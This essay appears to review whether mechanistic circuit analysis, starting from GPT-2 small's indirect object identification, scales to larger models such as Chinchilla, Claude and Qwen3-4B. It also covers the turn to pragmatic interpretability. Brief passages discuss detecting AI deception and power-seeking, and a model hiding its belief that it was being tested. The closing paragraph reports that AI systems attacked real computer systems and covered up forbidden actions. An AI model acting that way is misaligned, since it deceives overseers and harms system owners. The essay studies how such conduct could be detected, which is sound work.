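Both sides held that a list of important heads is not an explanation. Shlegeris argued that researchers also have to show that the heads work as described, and Nanda agreed. The 2022 paper had tried both to identify the important heads and to show what they do, which is more than most automated methods attempt.

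Near the end, Shlegeris remarked that, as far as he knew, no interpretability work had ever succeeded by his definition on a model trained on a real task. That presumably includes his own paper. His remark does not contradict the paper's results. The paper had reported that the circuit failed its hardest test, and Shlegeris was now applying a much higher standard than the paper's.

Greenblatt suggested a way for Nanda to prove him wrong. Someone could take a task that a large model does far better than a small one, explain how the large model does it, and add that explanation to the small model. If this brought the small model 80% of the way to the large model's performance, the explanation must contain something the small model lacked. Greenblatt thought this was much harder than anything the field had done. IOI could not have served as the task, since GPT-2 small already gets it right almost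 every time.

In a comment on the dialogue, John Wentworth argued that researchers should look for small sets of variables that almost completely determine some part of a model's behaviour. These would be useful even before anyone had a full explanation, because they would show what could be ignored. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that finding circuits already does this, and still works on large models when the aim is to explain a piece of their behaviour. But he said that even on such pieces, researchers don't get to 99% while keeping the circuit small.

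Shah's description fits indirect object identification in GPT-2 small quite well, since Elimadi's circuit had to become many times larger to account for 95% of the behaviour rather than 85%.

### The argument that explaining GPT-4 is infeasible

Taken together, the doubts about labour, easy tasks and partial explanations form an argument that nobody could explain a model like GPT-4 in the way that the Redwood team explained IOI. It has four premises:

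1. The effort of explaining a behaviour grows steeply with the size of the model.
2. People have to do most of the work.
3. IOI is no harder to explain than a typical behaviour.
4. Safety requires a complete explanation, or something close to it.

If all four are true, the months the team spent on IOI would be about the least time needed to explain one behaviour. A larger model would multiply that time, and a complete explanation would require repeating the work for every behaviour the model has.

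#### Does effort grow with size?

A natural first step is to compare parameters. GPT-3, the largest OpenAI model whose size was public, has 175 billion of them:

175,000,000,000 / 124,439,808 ≈ 1,406

GPT-3 has about 1,400 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Explaining IOI in GPT-3 would take 1,400 times as long only if the work grew in proportion to the number of parameters.

GPT-3 has about 1,400 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, but a search like the one for IOI probably wouldn't take 1,400 times as many experiments. GPT-3 has 8 times as many layers, and its residual stream is 16 times as wide. The matrices in each layer grow with the square of the width, so most of the extra parameters come from wider layers. Path patching treats an attention head as a single unit however large its matrices are, so most of the extra parameters don't add experiments. Larger heads may well do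 more things and be harder to interpret, though.

The table below shows how much the answer depends on what the effort scales with. Its figures are based on a guess that the original analysis took six months.

| If the effort grows with | GPT-2 small | GPT-3 | Ratio | Six months becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The logarithm of the parameters | 18.6 | 25.9 | 1.4 | 8 months |
| Layers | 12 | 96 | 8 | 4 years |
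| Attention heads | 144 | 9,216 | 64 | 32 years |
| Parameters | 124 million | 175 billion | 1,406 | 700 years |
| Direct routes from one head to a later one | 9,504 | 42 million | 4,400 | 2,200 years |

The estimates range from eight months to more than two thousand years, and none of the writers in 2023 had the data to choose between them. Even the last row is not an upper limit, because the larger model might do the task in a more complicated way. The heads in GPT-2 medium that ignored both names were weak evidence of this. But *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that the overall IOI algorithm stays the same as models grow, even when individual components change, so a researcher who already knew the algorithm could skip much of the work.

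Parameter count isn't a reliable measure of what a model can do either. On AXRP, Nanda called parameters "somewhat overrated" and said that DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion, was about as good as Google's PaLM, with around 600 billion. If models of such different sizes can be equally capable, the number of behaviours to explain doesn't simply follow from parameter count. That number presumably grows as models become more capable, and this may be a bigger problem for a complete explanation than the work of explaining each behaviour.

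#### Do people have to do the work?

When Casper wrote in February 2023, people still did nearly all the work of finding and interpreting circuits. Within the year, ACDC had automated much of the search for heads. Of the four premises, this one now holds up least well, because AI agents can attempt the interpretation too.

Charbel-Raphaël considered automated interpretability research potentially harmful in itself, because a better understanding of models could also help people build more powerful ones. That is a reason not to automate the work, but not a reason to think people must do it by hand. In his later review he was somewhat more sympathetic to automating this kind of research.

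#### Is IOI an easy case?

The premise that IOI is no harder than a typical behaviour seems right, given how the Redwood team chose it and how much more trouble Greenblatt had with "is" and "was".

This premise weakens the optimists' case more than it strengthens the sceptics' case. The optimists need IOI to be reasonably representative, because otherwise success on it is little evidence for anything beyond IOI. The sceptics could drop the premise if the other three premises were well supported.

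#### Does safety require a complete explanation?

The writers disagreed most about how complete an explanation needs to be, partly because they had different purposes in mind. Nanda thought the gist of how a model does something could be enough for many purposes. But he accepted that a plan to list every feature in a model, to rule out any deceptive ones, would need an explanation that was something like 99.9% complete.

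Habryka suggested that if someone asks a model an innocuous question and the components associated with murder and deception become active, that is informative even if most of the model remains unexplained. Greenblatt thought a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity would work better for this. That may well be right, but the objection is about which tool is best, and it implies that a partial view of a model's internals can be useful.

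Greenblatt thought that finding deception could be much easier than ruling it out, for instance if an analysis led researchers to inputs that make a model try to seize power. He thought ruling it out might be impossible even with a 100% explanation, because that explanation would be a huge program and somebody would still have to understand how all its parts interact. He doubted that such evidence would ever shift his odds against deception by more than a factor of ten.

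If he is right, a complete explanation is neither necessary for catching a dangerous model nor sufficient for certifying a safe one. The infeasibility argument still applies to anyone who wants to certify a model by explaining all of it, but it is much weaker against someone looking for particular warning signs.

A good defense of the premise, though, is that the parts a partial explanation leaves out may be the ones that matter. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases that no simple rule covers, and that risks often arise in those cases. The IOI circuit clearly illustrates the point about complexity, since Zhang and colleagues' tests showed that someone who relied on it to predict GPT-2 small's mistakes would have missed most of them.

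### Size and access

GPT-4 also posed a problem unrelated to the four premises. When Filan asked on AXRP how large the model behind ChatGPT was, Nanda said that OpenAI had not made this public and gave the figure for GPT-3 instead. A month later, GPT-4's size was not public either, so nobody outside the company could calculate a ratio like the 1,400 except from rumours.

The more basic difficulty was that outsiders did not have GPT-4's weights, which both knockouts and path patching require. They could not have analysed a model the size of GPT-2 small either if its weights were secret. OpenAI's own staff had GPT-4's weights, so the only obstacles for them were its size and complexity. DeepMind's researchers had similar access to Chinchilla, and in 2023 they did try circuit analysis on it.

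A company can grant access whenever it chooses, for example by letting outside researchers run experiments on its computers, but this would not answer Casper's complaint about labour or Greenblatt's demand for 99%. Very few people could have attempted an IOI-style explanation of GPT-4 in 2023, so the absence of one was not evidence that the model's size made it impossible.

Anthropic's later work on its own Claude models is better evidence about the effect of model size, since the company had full access to them. Charbel-Raphaël noted in his review that Anthropic had used sparse autoencoders on Claude Sonnet but not on the larger Opus, and he attributed this to the computing power the method needs.

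## Whether circuit analysis carried over to larger models

The infeasibility argument of 2023 depended on the premise that explaining a behaviour takes much more work in a larger model. Wang and colleagues had only slight evidence for this, from the heads in GPT-2 medium that attended to neither name. Other researchers have since analysed circuits in models from about 3 to more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small, and their results only partly support the premise.

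### The same circuit in GPT-2 medium

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the path patching on GPT-2 medium, which has 384 attention heads compared with GPT-2 small's 144. They found every class of head from the 2022 circuit, and the model preferred the right name in all 1,000 test sentences.

The clearest difference was in the negative heads. In GPT-2 small, the two Negative Name Mover Heads work against the right answer. In GPT-2 medium, head 19.1 supports it by attending only to the second "John" and lowering the score of "John". This head had a larger direct effect on the logit difference than any other. The larger model's method is arguably tidier, which one wouldn't expect if complexity simply grew with size.

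Merullo and colleagues also asked whether the model uses these heads for other tasks. If every task had its own unrelated circuit, they argue, a full set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. In their other task, Colored Objects, the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model must name the colour of one. GPT-2 medium always named one of the three colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time.

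The Colored Objects circuit starts and ends like the IOI circuit. Duplicate token heads and induction heads detect that "pencil" has occurred before, and mover heads copy a colour to the output. In the middle, IOI uses inhibition heads to steer the mover heads away from a name, while Colored Objects uses three "content gatherer" heads to steer them towards the object in the question. The two circuits contain 32 distinct heads in total and share 25 of them (78%).

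The inhibition heads were active in Colored Objects too, but they spread their attention over all the colours and so gave the mover heads no useful signal. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and head 19.1 to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

That number is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong before they could point the heads at them. Head 19.1 lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so redirecting it was bound to help, and doing only that raised accuracy to 78.1%. The result for the inhibition heads is more informative. Redirecting them alone raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as the IOI circuit predicts. So an explanation of one task in GPT-2 small correctly predicted the effect of an intervention on another task in a larger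 model.

If tasks share heads, each new explanation should take less work than the last, as the commenter on Nanda's walkthrough had wanted. But Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects because they expected it to need a process similar to IOI's, and they note that the Greater-Than circuit in GPT-2 small has essentially no overlap with the IOI circuit.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

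GPT-2 medium is still a very small model. The most direct test of scaling was *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind, July 2023), which studied the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. Chinchilla has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 heads in all.

Lieberum and colleagues tested Chinchilla on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions on many subjects. A model has to work out which answer is right and then give its letter, A, B, C or D. They tried to explain only the second step and left out how Chinchilla knows the answer. Smaller models of the same family can't do the task, and their scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing.

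| Model size | Scored on the letter | Scored on the text of the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model can get some of the answers right but can't match them to their letters. This makes the task a better test than IOI of whether researchers can explain what only large models do. However, Lieberum and colleagues warn that the skill may appear only in larger models because multiple-choice questions are rare in training text, not because it is hard. They also studied only six subjects on which Chinchilla does particularly well, so they too looked where an explanation was easier to find.

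#### Finding the heads

To find the components that write the letter, the team calculated how much each one adds to the logits of the four letters. If s(A) is what a component adds to the logit of A, then

direct effect = s(right letter) − average of s(A), s(B), s(C) and s(D)

Anything that raises the logits of all four letters equally cancels out, as in the logit difference for IOI. One run of the model gives this number for every component. Identifying the equivalent of the Name Movers therefore takes no more runs with 5,120 heads than with 144, although each run takes far more compute.

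The team found that 32 heads and 13 MLPs, under 1% of the model's heads and MLPs, account for 80% of the total positive direct effect. When they replaced the outputs of all 45 components with outputs from a question with a different right answer, the model mostly gave the letter for that other question.

By what they attend to, the heads fall roughly into four groups:

- Correct Letter heads attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it.
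- Single Letter heads attend mostly to one fixed letter, whatever the answer.
- Uniform heads attend about equally to all four letters.
- Amplification heads attend to the last few words, and the team guessed that they strengthen a signal that is already there.

The Correct Letter heads play much the same role as the Name Movers. Path patching to their queries identified content gatherer heads, most prominently head 24.18, that are similar to those in GPT-2 medium. These content gatherer heads attend to the end of the correct answer's text and direct the Correct Letter heads to its letter.

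Lieberum and colleagues did not work out how the content gatherers find the right answer, so their 45 components correspond to the last stage of the IOI circuit rather than to all 26 heads. They also found results they couldn't explain. The two components with the largest direct effects mattered much less when the rest of the model could respond, possibly because of backup behaviour. On questions where the answer was B, replacing almost any one of the 45 had the opposite of the expected effect.

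#### Working out what the heads mean

The team then tried to determine what information the Correct Letter heads use. A head compares a query q with a key k by multiplying them. Splitting each into its average over many questions (q̄ and k̄) and its deviation from that average (q′ and k′) gives four terms:

q · k = q̄ · k̄ + q̄ · k′ + q′ · k̄ + q′ · k′

Only the last term distinguished the right letter from the wrong ones. The researchers compressed the deviations to three dimensions and found that the heads worked just as well on ordinary questions. The keys for A, B, C and D form four clusters in that space, at the corners of a tetrahedron. Four points need at least three dimensions to all be equally far apart, which left little room for further compression.

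The natural guess was that the three dimensions encode an item's position in a list, such as "second item". If so, the compressed heads should also work with other labels. The team tested this by changing the prompts.

| Change to the prompt | Effect on the compressed heads |
| --- | --- |
| Different separators, or no introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capitals, such as O, E, B and P, as labels | Recovered a third to a half of the loss |
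| 1, 2, 3 and 4 as labels | Apparently contributed nothing |

Chinchilla itself did badly with numbers, so the last row is weak evidence about the guess. The results for random capitals count more against it. The keys and queries for them pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were shorter, which suggests that the heads combine a general representation of position in a list with something specific to the letters A to D.

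Lieberum and colleagues wrote the heads' method as six lines of pseudocode, with variables such as "item_nums", but warned that these names are right only to a first approximation. One can't tell from the code what the heads would do with a list labelled 1, 2, C, D. They thought researchers would probably have to go back to the model's actual computations to make that kind of prediction.

#### What size changed

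The effort needed to analyze a circuit fairly clearly does not grow in proportion to model size, at least for locating the heads. Chinchilla has about 560 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, so if the IOI analysis took six months, proportional growth would mean around 280 years for a comparable analysis of Chinchilla. DeepMind's seven authors published their Chinchilla analysis eight months after the IOI preprint, though they left out much of the circuit.

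Model size did add other kinds of work. The team had to redesign its code extensively for large models and needed help from the people who ran DeepMind's language models. The team also called the manual work "very labor intensive" and wanted future researchers to automate as much of it as possible.

The difficulty of interpreting what the information means is harder to attribute to model size, because the IOI team had the same problem with the position signal in GPT-2 small. In both models, researchers found it much easier to trace where the information flows than to work out what it is.

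### Whether circuits grow with the model

Chinchilla and GPT-2 small were studied on different tasks, so comparing them can't show how one circuit changes with size. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* compares the same tasks across the Pythia models, which differ in size but share the same training data. The researchers used a fast gradient-based method to search for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points in training. For each model, they kept the smallest circuit that reached 80% of the model's performance.

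Heads changed function during training even when performance stayed level. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 began acting as a Name Mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, after which other heads performed that function. A list of heads, like the 26 in GPT-2 small, therefore describes a particular model at one point in its training.

The overall algorithm was more stable. For each step of the IOI algorithm, the researchers measured how much of the effect passes through the expected heads. In all the models that could do the task, the share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. This supports the claim that the algorithm carries over, though much of the effect at some steps may take another route. The smallest model that could do IOI had no Duplicate Token Heads in its circuit. The copy suppression heads in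 Pythia help by making the wrong name less likely, as head 19.1 does in GPT-2 medium, so GPT-2 small, the most studied model, seems to be the exception.

Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components was 0.72 for IOI, 0.9 for Greater-Than and 0.6 for choosing between "he" and "she". This is weak evidence because Pythia has only six sizes in that range, and a correlation of 0.72 among six points could easily be chance. A correlation also doesn't measure how fast circuits grow, and the infeasibility argument depends on that rate. Elimadi's results suggest that a threshold higher than 80% could have given very different circuit sizes.

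Small models can already do all of these tasks, and the larger Pythia models do them no better. The study is therefore encouraging about finding a known behaviour again in a bigger model, but it can't show how hard it is to explain behaviours that only the bigger model has. The researchers expected that more complex tasks might follow different trends.

### Hours per prompt in a commercial model

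By 2025, Anthropic was tracing circuits in a model that it sold to the public. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method. They train a more interpretable component to imitate the model's MLPs, then substitute it for them to form a "replacement model". They trace the individual steps from the prompt to the output and draw them as an attribution graph, whose nodes are recognisable features, such as "Texas", instead of whole attention heads. The method also makes the MLPs central to the analysis, whereas the IOI team had mostly left them unexplained.

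Anthropic researchers first tried circuit analysis on an 18-layer model and then on Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises the results. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude activates features for Texas and combines them with the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento.

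Another result is relevant to Casper's complaint that interpretability researchers only explain things they could have guessed. The team set out to show that Claude writes rhyming couplets without planning ahead, choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line. But features for "rabbit" were active before Claude began the line ending in that word, and suppressing them made it write a line ending in "habit" instead. Because this result contradicted the researchers' hypothesis, it is much better evidence for the method than a confirmed guess would be.

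Anthropic reported that understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words still took a few hours of human effort, and that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the detailed paper on Haiku, says that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. If every prompt takes three hours, whether or not the attempt succeeds, each useful result takes about 12 hours.

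Twelve hours is far less than the months that the IOI analysis took, but an attribution graph explains one prompt, while the IOI circuit covers thousands of sentences. Wang and colleagues also spent time testing whether their circuit was complete. Anthropic's figure excludes the time spent building the tools. The company wrote that it would need better methods, perhaps with help from AI, to handle the thousands of words that models write when they reason at length.

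### An explanation with 189 heads

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, from November 2026, is closer in spirit to the IOI paper, and its two authors apply the same three tests. Their main model, Qwen3-4B, is about 32 times the size of GPT-2 small and has 1,152 heads. They show it a dozen sentences, each followed by an invented label, such as "bar" for complaints and "foo" for compliments. The model then has to label a new sentence.

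They describe the process as a lookup:

1. About 20 heads in the middle layers copy the type of each sentence into the label that follows it.
2. At the end of the prompt, about 90 "reader" heads attend to the labels whose sentences match the new one, and copy those labels.
3. Heads and MLPs in the last layers turn this into a prediction.
4. Two dozen "brake" heads lower the score of whichever label came last, which stops the model from favouring it.

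A signal that some label has occurred twice activates the lookup, and part of that signal comes from duplicate-token heads. The components that suppress the output resemble the Negative Name Movers. So some of the parts the Redwood team found in 2022 also appear in this much larger circuit, which performs a task unrelated to names.

The faithfulness test kept the named heads and the late MLPs, and replaced the outputs of all other heads at the last position with outputs from similar prompts. The score is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, which is the same kind of quantity as the logit difference. These are the resulting scores, calculated from the differences that the paper reports:

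| Heads kept | Symbol labels (such as "foo") | Rare-word labels (such as "zorp") |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

The paper reports that the 79 heads keep about 60% of the score for both kinds of label, but with this type of replacement the figures work out to 59% for rare words and only 49% for symbols.

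The circuit later grew from 79 heads to 189, with the addition of 110 that matter when the labels are ordinary words. The enlarged circuit scores more than twice as high as the whole model, because many of the heads left out of it lower the score. The paper concludes that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. But by the 2022 definition of faithfulness, the 189 heads are less faithful than the 79, because their score is further from the whole model's. The gap grows from 0.28 to 0.89 for symbols and from 0.47 to 1.26 for rare words. The test is also easier than the original one, because the model runs normally at every position before the last.

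The circuit also failed a strict test of minimality, because no single head was necessary. Removing the most important head lowered the score by 0.14, out of a total effect of about 1.3. Some heads might have passed the more lenient test from 2022, which removes a head's substitutes first, but the study did not include it.

The circuit has to be large because no head adds more than 0.2 to the score directly, so an effect of 1.3 needs at least seven heads (1.3 / 0.2 = 6.5). In practice, 14 heads carried half of the effect and 46 carried 80%. The heads aren't just copies of one another. Removing 17 readers lowered the score for rare-word labels by 0.89. Quadrupling the output of three others recovered only about half of that loss, and multiplying it by eight made things worse.

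As in Chinchilla, the explanation worked less well on altered prompts. A formula for how much each reader attends to the matching labels was fitted on prompts with 12 examples. It predicted attention reasonably well on prompts with one example of each type, with a median error of 0.07. On prompts with 18 examples, the median error was 0.15, above the limit of 0.07 set in advance.

This circuit contains 16% of its model's heads, close to the 18% in the IOI circuit. Two circuits for different tasks can't establish a trend, but if the share stayed near that level, a circuit in a model the size of Chinchilla would have more than 800 heads. Nobody could explain that many one at a time, as the Redwood team did with 26. The 2026 paper already describes most of its heads as groups instead.

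There now seems to be less reason to think that explanations need a great deal of labour. Two people did this analysis with a single data-centre graphics processor, and found the same overall process in two other models from different companies.

### Whether a complete explanation is still the aim

As these results came in, researchers were also reconsidering what they wanted from them. In an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for continuing interpretability research. He described a race between interpretability and the growing power of AI models, and wanted interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

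Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued the opposite the same year in their AI Frontiers essay on the "misguided quest". They thought years of work had produced little of practical use, and that large networks, like other complex systems, probably can't be reduced to mechanisms simple enough for a person to understand. They preferred to work from the top down, starting with patterns across a whole network. Hendrycks knew this kind of work well, and Wang and colleagues had thanked him for feedback on the IOI paper.

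Amodei's goal of detecting most problems is much more modest than explaining everything a model does. Someone could agree with Hendrycks and Hiscott that complete explanations are out of reach and still think his goal is achievable.

A bigger change came from people who had done the reverse engineering themselves. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering over the past year. The team would now try to solve specific safety problems directly and measure its progress with experiments. The colleagues included Conmy, who co-wrote the IOI paper; McDougall, who explained head 10.7; and Kramár, who worked on Chinchilla with Nanda. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explained that the team wanted tasks it could test on today's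 models.

Nanda was one of the IOI result's most enthusiastic supporters in 2022. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead" and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

Not everyone followed, and *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes a continuing debate in which Leo Gao defends the ambitious aim of fully understanding neural networks from the bottom up. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the DeepMind post objected that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs around their uses, and asked what Newton or Darwin could have said about theirs in advance. Ngo made nearly the same argument in 2023, with the same weakness.

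*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a more practical objection. Looking inside a model takes more resources than examining only its behaviour, and under the new approach the two kinds of method have to compete. Researchers may end up continuing whatever work scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. This is a real risk, although the older approach had the reverse problem of producing explanations that nobody had found a use for.

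*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of the newer work. The method trains one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from that description. The better the rebuilt state matches the original, the more information the description must contain. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the method to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

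This is much closer than the IOI circuit to what safety researchers wanted in 2023. But such a description doesn't explain how the model arrived at its belief. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also points out that the describing model can make things up, and that the training doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods.

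Anthropic's interpretability team has now made a similar shift. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, it had turned towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

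The two teams' reasons differ somewhat. Nanda no longer saw a way to reach the original goal, while Lindsey's reasons are largely about urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may reveal less about what it is doing. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to find out why. For that work, Anthropic needs partial answers about its newest models sooner than it could get a complete explanation of an older one.
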